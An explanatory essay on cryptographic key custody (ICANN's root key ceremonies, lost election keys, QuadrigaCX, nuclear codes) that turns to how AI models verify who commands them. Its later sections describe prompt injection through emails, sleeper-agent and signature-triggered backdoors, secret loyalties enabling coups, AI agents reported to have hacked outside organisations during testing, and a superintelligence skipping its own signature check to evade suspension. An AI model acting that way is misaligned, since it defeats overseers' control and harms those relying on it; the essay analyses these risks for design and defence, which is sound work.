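Davies's first lesson was that ICANN needs next-of-kin contact details for every volunteer. Staff were lucky in Kaminsky's case because he was famous enough for reporters to find his relatives. But relatives may not know where the share is, because a holder who keeps its location properly secret keeps it from them too. Davies saw two options. Holders could leave enough clues for somebody to find the share after an emergency, or ICANN could assume that a dead holder's share is gone and plan accordingly.

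Steve Crocker suggested that each holder write down where their share is, encrypt the note, and split the decryption key among several people, who would agree to open the note only after the holder died. Holders could do this with software, without travelling. It would have saved Davies months, but anyone who gathered enough pieces of the keys while the holders were alive could find out where the shares were and try to steal them.

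Davies also wanted to bring the share holders together every five to ten years to test their cards and issue new ones, because smartcards do not last forever. He had planned to do so in 2020 or 2021 but did not because of the pandemic.

His last question was whether ICANN should have share holders at all, because the backups are stored beside the HSMs and could be lost with them ("fate sharing"). The shares would still help if a defect wiped every HSM of the same model but left the buildings intact. Four years later, under IANA's policy of October 2025, staff must still store the backups "in the equipment safe together with the HSM". For the newest HSMs, the practice statement has widened the group that can rebuild the key protecting transfers between devices, which now takes a quorum of five from either the share holders or the Crypto Officers.

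If too few share holders could come, PTI's disaster procedure calls for staff to generate and publish a temporary KSK without waiting for them. Resolver operators would then have to install it by hand. Losing the shares could therefore force a difficult replacement of the internet's trust anchor, but it would not leave the root without a key.

### Ceremonies without the officers

Absent Crypto Officers are a more urgent problem than a lost recovery share, because PTI needs three of them for each quarterly ceremony. In 2020, PTI twice came close to missing a ceremony.

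The first problem came on 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony, during maintenance on a safe. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Management in 2020*). A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the drilling set off defences inside the lock that made the job harder. Staff worried that they might not finish before the officers had to fly home. They held the ceremony four days late.

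Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling at all. The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April, and without one the signatures on the root's key list would have run out in July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) sets out four options, in descending order of preference:

| Option | Who would take part in person | Who could move on to the next option |
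|---|---|---|
| A. Hold the ceremony as planned | At least three officers from any country | The president of PTI |
| B. Move the date | Three officers who live in the United States | The president of ICANN, if no ceremony was possible by 8 May |
| C. Use El Segundo | Staff from the Los Angeles area | ICANN's board, if no ceremony was possible by 19 June |
| D. Stop signing the root | Nobody | |

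Option B left no spare officers, because Culpeper had exactly three in the United States and one could not come on the planned date. Option D would have required ICANN to persuade resolver operators worldwide to switch off signature checking within weeks. Operators who did not hear in time would have faced a high risk of widespread outages. ICANN thought Option D very unlikely.

Davies's team chose C. The Register (2020) reports that it considered drilling into three officers' deposit boxes, but after the trouble with the safe it asked the officers to send their metal keys instead. Four of El Segundo's seven officers wrapped their keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them to four different employees in Los Angeles. The employees left the bags closed until the ceremony, so that each officer could see on camera that their key was in the same condition as when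 they packed it.

Seven people, all PTI or ICANN staff, were in the room on 23 April. The officers followed on a private video call and could interrupt. To avoid repeating the exercise in the summer, staff had the HSM generate nine months of signatures instead of three. Because of its 180-day limit, ICANN kept the extra signatures and gave them to Verisign a quarter at a time. ICANN could now survive a longer closure, but it had to guard signatures that would be valid months later, and it had committed itself that far ahead to the keys they covered. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies* (2020) extended the arrangement, with another nine months of signatures planned for the first ceremony of 2021.

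### Can the officers refuse?

Sergey Myasoedov, who works on internet infrastructure, objected to the plan on a mailing list, writing that there was "no other source of confidence except TCRs" (the Trusted Community Representatives, who include the officers). Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that he hoped confidence did not rest on them alone, and pointed to the annual audit, the published footage and the software that anyone can inspect. He added that if people believed trust depended on the officers, ICANN had either explained its other controls badly or needed better ones.

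Davies's answer describes the system fairly and shows how much power the officers have. ICANN's board noted in 2020 that the two facilities "were expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" in a disaster. PTI's current procedure still lets staff film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes if the officers cannot come before the signatures expire, though staff should first ask for the officers' own keys if there is time. Before the pandemic, PTI had already drilled boxes when two officers resigned.

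The procedure covers officers who are "unavailable" and makes no separate provision for officers who stay away on purpose. If PTI's managers wanted to sign something improper and all seven officers at a site refused to come, staff could follow the same steps as in an epidemic once the signatures neared expiry. The officers could not prevent this, but they could make it slow, visible and embarrassing. They could tell the press and resolver operators, who might stop trusting the key.

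The recovery share holders have something closer to a veto, because they keep their shares in their own deposit boxes, not in PTI's building. PTI cannot open the backup without five of the shares. But PTI needs the backup only if all its HSMs fail, and even then it can make a new key.

According to Davies's slides, the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, since ICANN can replace the KSK after any break-in it detects. For this purpose, someone who can only witness access is nearly as useful as someone who can block it.

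ICANN could easily give the officers a real veto by letting them take their credentials home, because drilling open a deposit box in Culpeper or El Segundo would no longer make up for a missing officer. But if five of a site's seven officers then died or refused to take part, its HSMs would be locked, and one closed border might have the same effect. ICANN instead chose a system that can run without absent officers, accepting that officers who refuse to take part cannot stop it either.

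### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research made the opposite choice in its 2025 election, which it ran on Helios, an online voting system that encrypts every ballot. Three trustees held keys, and counting the votes required a partial decryption from each of them. Even two dishonest trustees working together could not have found out how anyone had voted.

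When voting closed in November, one trustee had irretrievably lost a private key, in what the association called an honest but unfortunate human mistake. The encrypted ballots were intact, but the other two trustees could not decrypt the result with their keys alone, so nobody could learn who had won. The association cancelled the election and held another, which ended in December.

For the new vote it required only two of the three trustees to decrypt the ballots, and promised them a written procedure for looking after their keys. If each trustee independently has a 1 per cent chance of losing a key, about 3 per cent of elections would be undecryptable under the old rule, which required all three, and about 0.03 per cent under the new one. However, any two trustees can now decrypt ballots without the third.

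The lost key did the association little harm because its voters could vote again. Losing a decryption key is usually worse than losing a signing key, because data encrypted under the lost key stays unreadable, whereas a verifier can accept a new signing key if somebody has a way to install it. ICANN's shares also protect a decryption key, but that key decrypts only a backup copy of the root signing key.

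### A death that hid a fraud

Gerald Cotten founded QuadrigaCX, once Canada's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and ran it largely alone from an encrypted laptop. He died in India in December 2018, and in January 2019 his widow told a court that she could not find his passwords. The company said that it owed its clients about 250 million Canadian dollars and that most of the cryptocurrency was in "cold wallets", whose keys are kept offline. It appeared at the time that the money still existed but that nobody alive could reach it.

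Ernst & Young, which the court appointed to oversee the case, traced the wallets. Anyone who knows a Bitcoin address can look up its balance, so the firm could see that most of the wallets it identified had been empty since April 2018, eight months before Cotten died.

In June 2020, staff of the Ontario Securities Commission, the province's financial regulator, reported that most of the missing money was lost through Cotten's own trading on the exchange, and rejected the theory that the losses came from keys that died with him. More than 76,000 clients were owed 215 million dollars, of which the trustee had recovered 46 million. Staff traced about 115 million of the missing 169 million to Cotten's trading. He had opened accounts under false names, credited them with money that did not exist, and traded against his clients. When he lost, he covered the gap with other clients' deposits. He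 lost another 28 million by gambling client assets on other exchanges and took millions more to pay for his lifestyle.

Because Cotten was the only key holder, outsiders could not tell a lost key from an empty account. The claim that his keys were lost was convincing because sole holders do sometimes die without passing on their secrets. A second holder might have discovered the fraud while Cotten was alive, as might a client or auditor who asked him to publish the wallet addresses and periodically sign a fresh message with their keys. A signed message shows that somebody can still use the key, which ICANN's yearly inventory does not show for the recovery shares.

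### Replacing a dead holder's share

Lawrence probably took over the share that Kaminsky had kept, since the published objectives for the 2022 ceremony include new credentials for the Crypto Officers but no new recovery shares. This was reasonable because the share was on a smartcard in an undamaged sealed bag. A share that is just a number on paper is less safe to pass on. A relative, lawyer or bank clerk may have copied it, and the copy may turn up years later, so the group needs to give the successor a new share and make the dead holder's share useless.

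Rebuilding the key to issue new shares would briefly expose it. In 1995 Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung published a method called proactive secret sharing, in which the holders renew their shares themselves without rebuilding the key.

In the earlier example, the secret is 5, the arithmetic is modulo 17, any three holders can act, and holders 1 to 5 have the shares 10, 4, 4, 10 and 5. Now holder 2 dies.

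1. Each of the four survivors picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at zero. They send each other the value of their parabola at the recipient's number.
2. Each survivor adds up the values, including their own, and adds the total to their old share. Suppose the four parabolas sum to 8x + 6x². Holder 1 adds 14 to 10 and gets 24, which is 7. The new shares of holders 3, 4 and 5 are 14, 2 and 8.
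3. Everyone erases their old share.
4. Three survivors work out the successor's share, which is the value of the new curve at 2. For holders 1, 3 and 4 the sum is 6·7 + 14 − 6·2 = 44, or 10.

Every parabola in the first step is zero at x = 0, so the secret does not change. Holders 3, 4 and 5 can check this by combining their shares: 10·14 − 15·2 + 6·8 = 158, which is 5 modulo 17. In the real protocol, the survivors mask their shares in the fourth step with more random curves, so that the successor learns only the final result. The protocol also checks for holders who send false values.

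Holder 2's old share now works only with other old shares, so the third step, in which the survivors erase theirs, is essential. If two of the four survivors forget, a thief who finds their old shares and the dead holder's has a quorum and can recover the secret, 5.

Herzberg and his colleagues meant groups to renew their shares regularly, without waiting for a death, so that a thief has to steal a quorum of shares between two renewals. This works well for shares on computers that can exchange messages, but much less well for a share in a bank vault, because each renewal requires a trip to the bank and takes the share out of its box for a few minutes. A share that nobody touches for eleven years, as Kaminsky's was, is well protected against thieves on the network, but a burglar has eleven years to find the others.

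The method also needs enough survivors to form a quorum. If three of the five had died, the remaining two could not have renewed their shares or made new ones.

### Credentials that belong to an office

ICANN chose Kaminsky as an individual, and when he died his place stayed empty until ICANN chose someone else. The authority to order a US nuclear strike belongs to an office, and the law sets in advance who fills it next. The President's code card, the "biscuit", identifies whoever holds the office. The military issues the card, can cancel it, and changes the codes regularly, so the system can keep working after a president dies or a card is lost.

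On 30 March 1981, a gunman shot Ronald Reagan. Hospital staff cut off his clothes, and by most accounts FBI agents collecting evidence took his nuclear authentication card with the rest of his belongings. A card is easy to replace, but it was harder to establish who was in command while Reagan was in surgery. Vice President George Bush was on a plane from Texas, and nobody invoked the 25th Amendment, which provides for a temporary transfer of power. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House until Bush returned, although the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate both come before the Secretary of State in the line of succession. A code could not have settled the question, because a card can identify its bearer only after somebody has decided who should have it.

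General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1997 to 2001, writes in his 2010 memoir that the White House mislaid President Clinton's codes for months around 2000. By his account, a Pentagon official came every month to look at the card, and each time accepted an aide's explanation that the President had it with him but was in an important meeting. The Pentagon learned of the loss only when it came to exchange the old codes for new ones and the aide had nothing to hand over. Retired officers have disagreed about the date of the loss, and the government has not published an account.

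If Shelton is right, for months the President was entitled to give an order but had no card to prove that it was his. The loss went unnoticed because nobody needed to use the card and the inspector accepted someone's word for it. It came to light when the scheduled change of codes required the card itself. Regular replacement therefore limits what a thief can do with an old code and also forces holders to show that they still have the current one.

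The planned handover is the system's strongest feature. An incoming president receives a briefing and a card before the inauguration, and at noon on 20 January the new codes replace the old ones, so the outgoing president does not have to hand anything over. In 2021 Donald Trump left for Florida hours before Joe Biden took the oath. An officer went with him carrying one of the satchels that contain the war plans, while another satchel waited in Washington, and Trump's codes still expired at noon.

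An outgoing root key-signing key (KSK) has to sign for its successor because no higher key can do so. A president's codes can lapse without a signature because the Pentagon controls the card, although it answers to the President. The officials who issue the codes know whom to recognise because the Constitution fixes the hour of the handover and Congress has counted the electoral votes. If two people claimed to be president at noon, those officials would have to decide whose card worked.

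## How do AI developers and researchers propose to verify who is in command?

Officials can check who won an election before they activate the president's card. An AI model has only the text and images it is given, so its developer has to decide in advance how it should recognise the people entitled to instruct it.

Few people have written about this directly. Searches for command credentials, signed orders and key quorums for very capable AI mostly find work on related problems, such as how chatbots rank instructions, how a small group could misuse obedient AI, and how software agents can prove that somebody authorised them. None of this work describes a model that checks a quorum's signature before acting.

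Two proposals come fairly close to verifying who is in command. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) proposes a way to make chatbots ignore commands hidden in emails and web pages. Software would replace a sensitive word such as "delete" in the user's request with a rare string of letters, and the model would act only on the string. The string is a password rather than a digital signature, so anyone who sees it can reuse it. *Being Honest with AIs* (Finnveden, 2025) suggests that a developer reserve a special phrase for messages it promises are true, so that a model has some reason to believe them. This has the same weakness, because the model would recognise the phrase but not the person who wrote it.

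### How current models rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to follow its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that sorts instructions into levels of authority. The levels below come from that document, and the examples are invented for an AI model that helps run Ana's dam.

| Level | Who supplies the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec | Never contribute to a catastrophe |
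| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Follow extra rules for teenage users |
| Developer | The company that built the application | Discuss nothing except the dam |
| User | The person typing | Draft an order to open gate 3 |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | Avoid swearing |
| None | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | An email containing "open gate 5" |

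Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one, and within a level, later instructions replace earlier ones. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the chain of command essentially the same as in the previous edition, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions.

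An order from Ana would reach the model roughly as follows:

1. The dam's software sends her message to OpenAI's servers over an encrypted connection, together with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account.
2. OpenAI's servers check the API key. If it is valid, they accept the request.
3. The servers combine the messages into one long sequence, with markers that show the role of each: system, developer, user, assistant or tool.
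4. The model reads the sequence and responds as its training has taught it to respond to each role.

Cryptography protects the first two steps. The connection depends on a certificate authority, as a visit to any website does. By the fourth step, only a label set by the application is left, and the model has no way to check that Ana typed the message. OpenAI notes that in some applications the model cannot determine whether there is a user separate from the developer. Developers can also send messages labelled as the model's own that the model did not generate. If the dam's software mistakenly put a stranger's email in the developer's slot, the email would carry the developer's authority.

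The label gives a message only its default rank. The model still has to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the intent behind a higher-ranked one, whether a later message has replaced it, and whether it is a mistake. It should ignore instructions in quoted text and tool results unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them authority. The 2026 edition calls for more judgment. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human oversight.

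OpenAI does not describe the model checking a signature in this process. The model learns to follow the ranking through training, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. An attacker who wants a model to obey an email can keep rewording it, whereas a thousand failed attempts to forge Ana's signature bring a forger no closer. If a hidden instruction worked once in a thousand tries, an attacker who sent a thousand emails would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

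A model could check signatures itself by running a program that does the arithmetic, but the answer would come back as a tool result, which has no authority by default. The developer would have to instruct the model to rely on that result, and the model would have to follow the instruction every time. It is safer to put the check in ordinary software between the model and the gate, where clever wording cannot affect it. That software can verify whether Ana signed an order, but it cannot stop the model from misunderstanding what she wanted.

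### How Claude's constitution treats claims of authority

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which ranks Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then users. As at OpenAI, the rank depends on someone's role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who types into an ordinary chat window counts as a user.

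Claude should assume by default that it is not talking to Anthropic and should distrust unverified claims that a message comes from the company. If text in a user's message claims to come from the operator, Claude should normally trust it no more than it trusts the user. The exception is text that asks Claude to be more careful than the operator requires, because Claude would do that for a user anyway. Ana's controller could likewise obey an order to stop accepting her key, whoever signed it.

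The constitution also covers approvals relayed by other AI agents. If an agent that can't approve something itself tells Claude that a person has approved it, Claude should treat this as a report of an approval and check it against other information, especially before doing anything irreversible. Authority cannot grow as it passes down the chain. Ana's certificate for Ben works on the same principle, except that the controller can verify Ana's signature, whereas Claude usually has to judge how plausible the report is and how easily someone could have tampered with the channel.

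Anthropic hopes to establish trusted communication with Claude in both directions but does not specify a method. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists claims of authority as an unresolved question.

Neither company's ranking binds the people who train the model. A system message cannot override a root rule, but OpenAI writes the root rules, so it can change them and train later models on the new text. Mowshowitz warned in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that, under the February 2025 edition, anyone with access to the highest level could take control of the system and point it at any objective. The closest equivalent to a root key for these models is the ability to change their training, which companies protect with staff permissions and computer security.

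### If someone steals Claude's weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model on their own computers. Askell and colleagues tell Claude that if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping, stop obeying by default, and try to become passive. The same applies if Anthropic's official decision-making processes are engaged in extreme misconduct.

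Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. Claude might be wrong about what has happened, or might have been tricked, and Anthropic does not want Claude's opinion of its overseers to justify dangerous behaviour. Anthropic also wants no doubt about whether rogue behaviour is in line with the constitution, so that people who find a Claude model escaping or sabotaging know that something has gone wrong with it.

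This rule serves some of the same purposes as revoking a key. A thief may be able to block a revocation message, but Claude is supposed to reach its own conclusion from the evidence, so the rule, like an expiry date, doesn't depend on a message arriving. It is less exact than an expiry date, because Claude has to judge what counts as "strong evidence", and a careful thief would show the stolen model nothing suspicious.

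Revocation also assumes that a thief can't alter the verifier. Someone who steals Claude's weights has the verifier, like a burglar who has carried off Ana's controller and can write a new public key into its memory. Further training can remove a model's refusals cheaply. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 US cents, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A thief with the weights would not need the service, and under the constitution, Claude should not resist retraining.

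The rule is probably more useful against a thief who cannot retrain the model, or an insider who has to use it as it is. It also creates a new way to attack the rightful users. If somebody without a key uses forged documents to convince Claude that criminals control Anthropic, Claude should stop working for everyone in that conversation. The harm would usually be limited to that conversation, because Claude normally starts each one without a memory of others. For the same reason, a genuine alarm doesn't spread. A DNS resolver that accepts a revocation records it and continues to apply it, but a stolen copy of Claude that has refused in one conversation may have no record of the theft in the next.

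### When one person commands many AIs

Most of the safeguards in earlier sections protect the rightful holder against thieves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the danger that the rightful holder uses the AI to seize power. Their report *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

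In *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, they point out that even dictators depend on other people today. Soldiers, officials and engineers have to cooperate, and a coup can fail because enough of them refuse. AI systems that replaced these people could remove that check, and the report identifies three ways it might happen:

- Singular loyalty. An institution's AI workforce openly obeys its leader, where human staff would also have had loyalties to the law and to each other.
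- Secret loyalty. An AI appears to serve its users but covertly serves someone else, perhaps the person who trained it.
- Exclusive access. A few people have AI capabilities that nobody else can match or inspect.

A secret loyalty is like a second trust anchor hidden in the controller's memory. The controller accepts every order signed by Ana, but it also accepts every order signed by the person who installed the hidden key, and tests with Ana's key would never reveal the hidden one.

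Researchers have shown that a trigger in the input can switch a model's behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) uses a digital signature as the trigger. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature, hidden in slight changes to the data, and if there is one, it gives whatever answer the signer wants. An auditor who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find one that triggers the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature.

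Researchers have shown that it is possible to build a model that obeys signed orders, though they presented this as a threat. The method works on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. An auditor who could examine the model's inner workings might still find the signature check.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write rules against assisting coups into model specifications, terms of service and government contracts, and have several independent groups test whether the models follow them. They also recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties, protect them against tampering, and share access to the most powerful capabilities with several independent parties. They say governments should require these measures, buy military AI from more than one provider, and make sure that no single person directs enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

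The last recommendation is the most relevant to command credentials because it limits how much any one credential can command, while the others mostly concern what an AI will do or who can inspect it. It resembles the Cyber Safety Review Board's advice to limit each signing key to one customer. Its weakness is that nobody knows how many systems would be enough for a coup, and the number would fall as the systems improved. Using several providers also gives less protection than it appears to if their models share a flaw, just as having several key holders does if they can all fail together.

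Askell and colleagues absolutely forbid Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power, and they compare Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has historically stopped such attempts. OpenAI also has root rules against contributing to catastrophes, but it puts more weight on the chain of command than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". A model that judges its commanders may refuse a tyrant, but it may also misjudge a legitimate government and refuse it.

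### Keeping an AI encrypted

Two older proposals use a secret key to control what an AI can do to the outside world. Both depend on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

Ana's small RSA key from the first section illustrates the idea. To encrypt 2 and 4 with her public key, (33, 3), someone cubes each number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. This gives 8 for the 2, and 31 for the 4, since 4³ = 64. A worker who sees only 8 and 31 multiplies them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. Ana decrypts 17 with her private key and gets 8, which is 2 × 4. The worker has multiplied the two numbers without seeing them. RSA allows only multiplication, but in 2009 Craig Gentry found a method that allows both addition and multiplication, and any computation can be built from those two.

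In 2010 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* to run a dangerous AI entirely under such encryption. The box would also contain the arbiter, a tamper-proof program that tests whether an AI is friendly. The dangerous AI could give the arbiter the code for a new AI. If the new AI passed, the arbiter would delete the dangerous one, put the new one in its place and let it send a single message out. Anything else that left the box would be meaningless to anyone without the private key.

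Andrew Trask, a machine learning researcher, applied a similar idea to neural networks in *Building Safe A.I.* (2017). He trained a small encrypted network to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Its predictions were also encrypted, and whoever had the secret key could decrypt a single prediction or the whole network. Trask thought this would give people an advantage over a superintelligence, because the AI could affect the world only through answers that someone chose to decrypt.

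In both proposals the key controls the AI's output but does not determine whose orders the AI follows. An obedient AI can still act after its commander loses the key, but losing the key to Christiano's box would lock the AI in permanently. Stealing that key would be as serious as stealing a command key, because the thief could decrypt the AI and set it free.

The main practical obstacle is speed. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* calls homomorphic encryption "extremely slow". If a language model needed a trillion multiplications to produce one word, and each took a hundredth of a second under encryption, one processor would take about 300 years per word. A hundredth of a second is roughly what a well-known scheme of the late 2010s needed for a single logical operation on two bits. Newer methods pack thousands of numbers together and are far faster, but a developer who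 used them would still be at a serious disadvantage to competitors who did not.

Christiano's box also needs a reliable test of friendliness, which nobody has. Trask's demonstration used an encryption scheme derived from one that cryptographers had already published attacks on. The key holder has to read the AI's answers to use it, so a persuasive answer could do harm without breaking any encryption.

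The same post proposes secure multi-party computation instead, on the grounds that it would be much faster. Several computers would each hold shares of the AI's data, as in Shamir's scheme, and exchange messages to compute on the shares without combining them. The method can be made secure without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard, so unlimited computing power would not break it. It fails if too many of the computers' operators collude, so the choice of k and n matters here too. With this method, the holders would also have to cooperate on every step of the AI's work.

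### Signed permission for AI agents

Engineers have made the most practical progress with AI agents, which book travel, write code and make purchases for people. The operator of a website that receives an order from an agent needs to know whom the agent is acting for and what that person allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adapts two existing standards for this purpose. OAuth 2.0 lets someone give an app limited access to an account, such as a calendar, without sharing a password, and OpenID Connect lets people sign in to one website with their account at another.

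Their framework uses three signed statements, called tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and its properties. The third, the delegation token, links the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long. If Ana wanted an agent to manage gate 3 in June, her delegation token might allow it to open that gate halfway until 30 June. The controller would check the signatures, gate number and date in ordinary software. Even if a malicious email tricked the agent, it could not open gate 5.

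Someone could still trick the agent into opening gate 3 at the wrong moment. The token is evidence that Ana authorised the agent, but not that she wants this particular order. South and colleagues also propose turning a person's plain-language instructions into formal access rules that people can inspect, but the rules have to be written before the agent meets the situation.

If Ana changes her mind on 10 June, the controller has to find out. Existing internet standards offer several ways to withdraw a permission:

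| Method | What happens | How long the agent keeps its access |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token reaches its end date | Until 30 June |
| No renewal | The agent holds a short-lived token and has to keep asking for new ones, which the server now refuses | Up to the life of one token, often an hour or less |
| Live check | The controller asks the server about the token before each order | Until the next order |
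| Notification | The server tells the controller that Ana has withdrawn permission | Until the message arrives |

Browsers use the same methods for certificates, with the same weaknesses. Under RFC 7009, the 2013 standard for cancelling OAuth tokens, the issuing server stops honouring a cancelled token, but a controller that only checks signatures will go on accepting it. RFC 7662, from 2015, lets the controller ask the server whether a token is still valid.

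Short delays in cutting off access are more serious when the user is an agent. An hour of leftover access may be harmless with a person who sends two or three orders a day, but an agent that sends one order a second could send 3,600 before its token expired. Ana could shorten the token's life to a minute, but the agent would then have to renew it 1,440 times a day, and the dam would stop taking its orders within a minute of a server fault.

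Withdrawing a credential is harder still when agents delegate to other agents. In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues at Google described the macaroon, a token whose holder can add restrictions and pass it on without contacting the issuer. Ana's agent could give a helper a macaroon that works only for closing the gate, and the helper could not remove the restriction. The issuer, however, may not know which helpers exist. If it cancels the original token, every copy derived from it fails too, provided that each service checks for cancellation. Cancelling only one helper's token requires some record of who received what. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, treats withdrawal across such chains as an open problem in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025).

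Adoption is also uneven. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, added rules based on OAuth in 2025 and recommends short-lived tokens, but leaves authorisation optional. An unrevoked permission is as dangerous for agents as it was for Ronin, whose attackers used one that should have ended months earlier.

Cancelling a token stops only the access the token gave. An agent may already have created an account, saved a password or started a program on another machine, and none of these depends on the token. The agent may also find a way around the check. For example, CNA notes that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

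## Would these methods work if the system taking orders were a superintelligence?

Nobody seems to have published a design that applies the internet's methods to an obedient superintelligence, so the scheme below is invented for illustration. It borrows its quorums from ICANN and its separate replacement keys from The Update Framework.

- Nine commanders each have a key. The AI carries out an order only if at least five of them have signed it. Every order has a serial number and an end date no more than 30 days away.
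- Seven guardians, none of them a commander, have keys with only two uses. Any four guardians can suspend the commanders' keys at once, or sign a new list of commanders' keys, which also ends a suspension.
- The AI's builders install the guardians' public keys, and no message can change them.
- Without a valid order, the AI starts nothing new. A suspension cancels all current orders, and the AI brings unfinished work to a safe stop.

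Suppose for now that nobody can forge a signature and that the AI follows these rules exactly.

### Five cases

| What happens | Who can command afterwards | Repair | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commander dies | The other eight | The guardians name a successor | Nothing |
| A thief copies two commanders' keys | The rightful commanders | The guardians replace the two keys | Nothing, if somebody notices in time |
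| A thief copies five commanders' keys | Both sides | The guardians suspend all nine keys and sign a new list | Whatever the AI did for the thief |
| A thief copies four guardians' keys | Whoever signed the latest list | None within the scheme | The loss of secure control |
| One attack kills all 16 holders | Nobody | None within the scheme | The loss of all control |

After a commander dies, fewer of the others can be absent before absences block an order. If each is absent 10 per cent of the time, the chance of this rises from 0.09 per cent to 0.5 per cent. ICANN searched for Kaminsky's share after he died, but nobody has to search for the dead commander's key, because the new list leaves it out.

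A guardian's death does more harm here, because nobody can name a successor. If each guardian has a 2 per cent chance of dying in any year, there is a 40 per cent chance that fewer than four will be alive after 30 years. Letting the guardians change their own list would fix this, but anyone who stole four of their keys could then remove the rightful guardians for good.

A thief who has copied two keys can't issue orders, but needs only three more. If each holder has a 1 per cent chance of being corruptible, the two copies raise the thief's chance of completing a quorum from about 1 in 80 million to 1 in 30,000. Copying a key leaves the original in the safe, so the theft can go unnoticed. The guardians would therefore do well to replace all nine keys every year, whether or not anyone suspects a theft.

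With five copied keys, the thief and the rightful commanders can both give orders, and the AI cannot tell them apart. The guardians can, by meeting the commanders in person, and four of them can then restore control. The thief's sensible first order would therefore be one that keeps the guardians quiet. The scheme could forbid orders against them, but the thief could order something that cuts off their phones as a side effect. (A resolver cannot do anything to ICANN, whatever key it trusts.)

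One remedy is to let the AI work only while it has a statement from four guardians that is less than a day old. With the same 10 per cent absence rate, this would stop the AI by accident about one day a year. It would also bring the guardians' keys, which matter most, out of their safes every day.

Four guardians' keys give a thief more power than five commanders' keys, because the thief can use them to name nine new commanders. On the 1 per cent assumption, the probability of a corrupt quorum of guardians is about 1 in 3 million, 28 times that of a corrupt quorum of commanders. Adding the guardians makes recovery possible but also makes a takeover more likely. If the thief copied the four keys, the rightful guardians can still sign lists, and control passes back and forth. If the thief took the only copies, the other three guardians are too few to sign a list. Requiring the commanders to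 consent to a new list would stop this thief, but a thief with five commanders' keys could then refuse consent for ever. One group must have final authority, so a thief who obtains its quorum can take control.

An attack on a joint meeting might kill all 16 holders. Their last orders would expire within 30 days, and the AI would then stop acting. An enemy who only wanted to stop the AI could do so by killing five commanders and four guardians. The holders could sign a list of successors in advance, much as US law fixes who follows the President, but each successor would then gain from the killings. Engineers might be able to install new keys by hand, but then someone who controlled the engineers could command the AI without any of the 16 keys.

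### A verifier with aims of its own

The five cases rest on the assumption that the AI applies the rules as a resolver does. A resolver gains nothing by accepting or rejecting a key. But if training left a superintelligence with a strong tendency to finish what it starts, a suspension would be an obstacle, and the guardians' keys would be a way around it.

If the signature check is part of the AI itself, the AI could get around it without the keys, by skipping the check or editing the trust anchor in its own memory. Cryptography stops people without a key from fooling a verifier that works correctly, but it can't ensure that the verifier does the check. A credential therefore lets an obedient AI identify whose orders to follow, but does not make an AI obedient.

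The builders could put the check in simple software outside the AI, between it and whatever it controls. That works for a sluice gate, which has one motor and one wire. A superintelligence that advised governments, wrote software and talked to millions of people would affect the world through many routes. The check would have to cover all of them and withstand the AI's attempts to get past it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had gained access to outside organisations' computers without permission.

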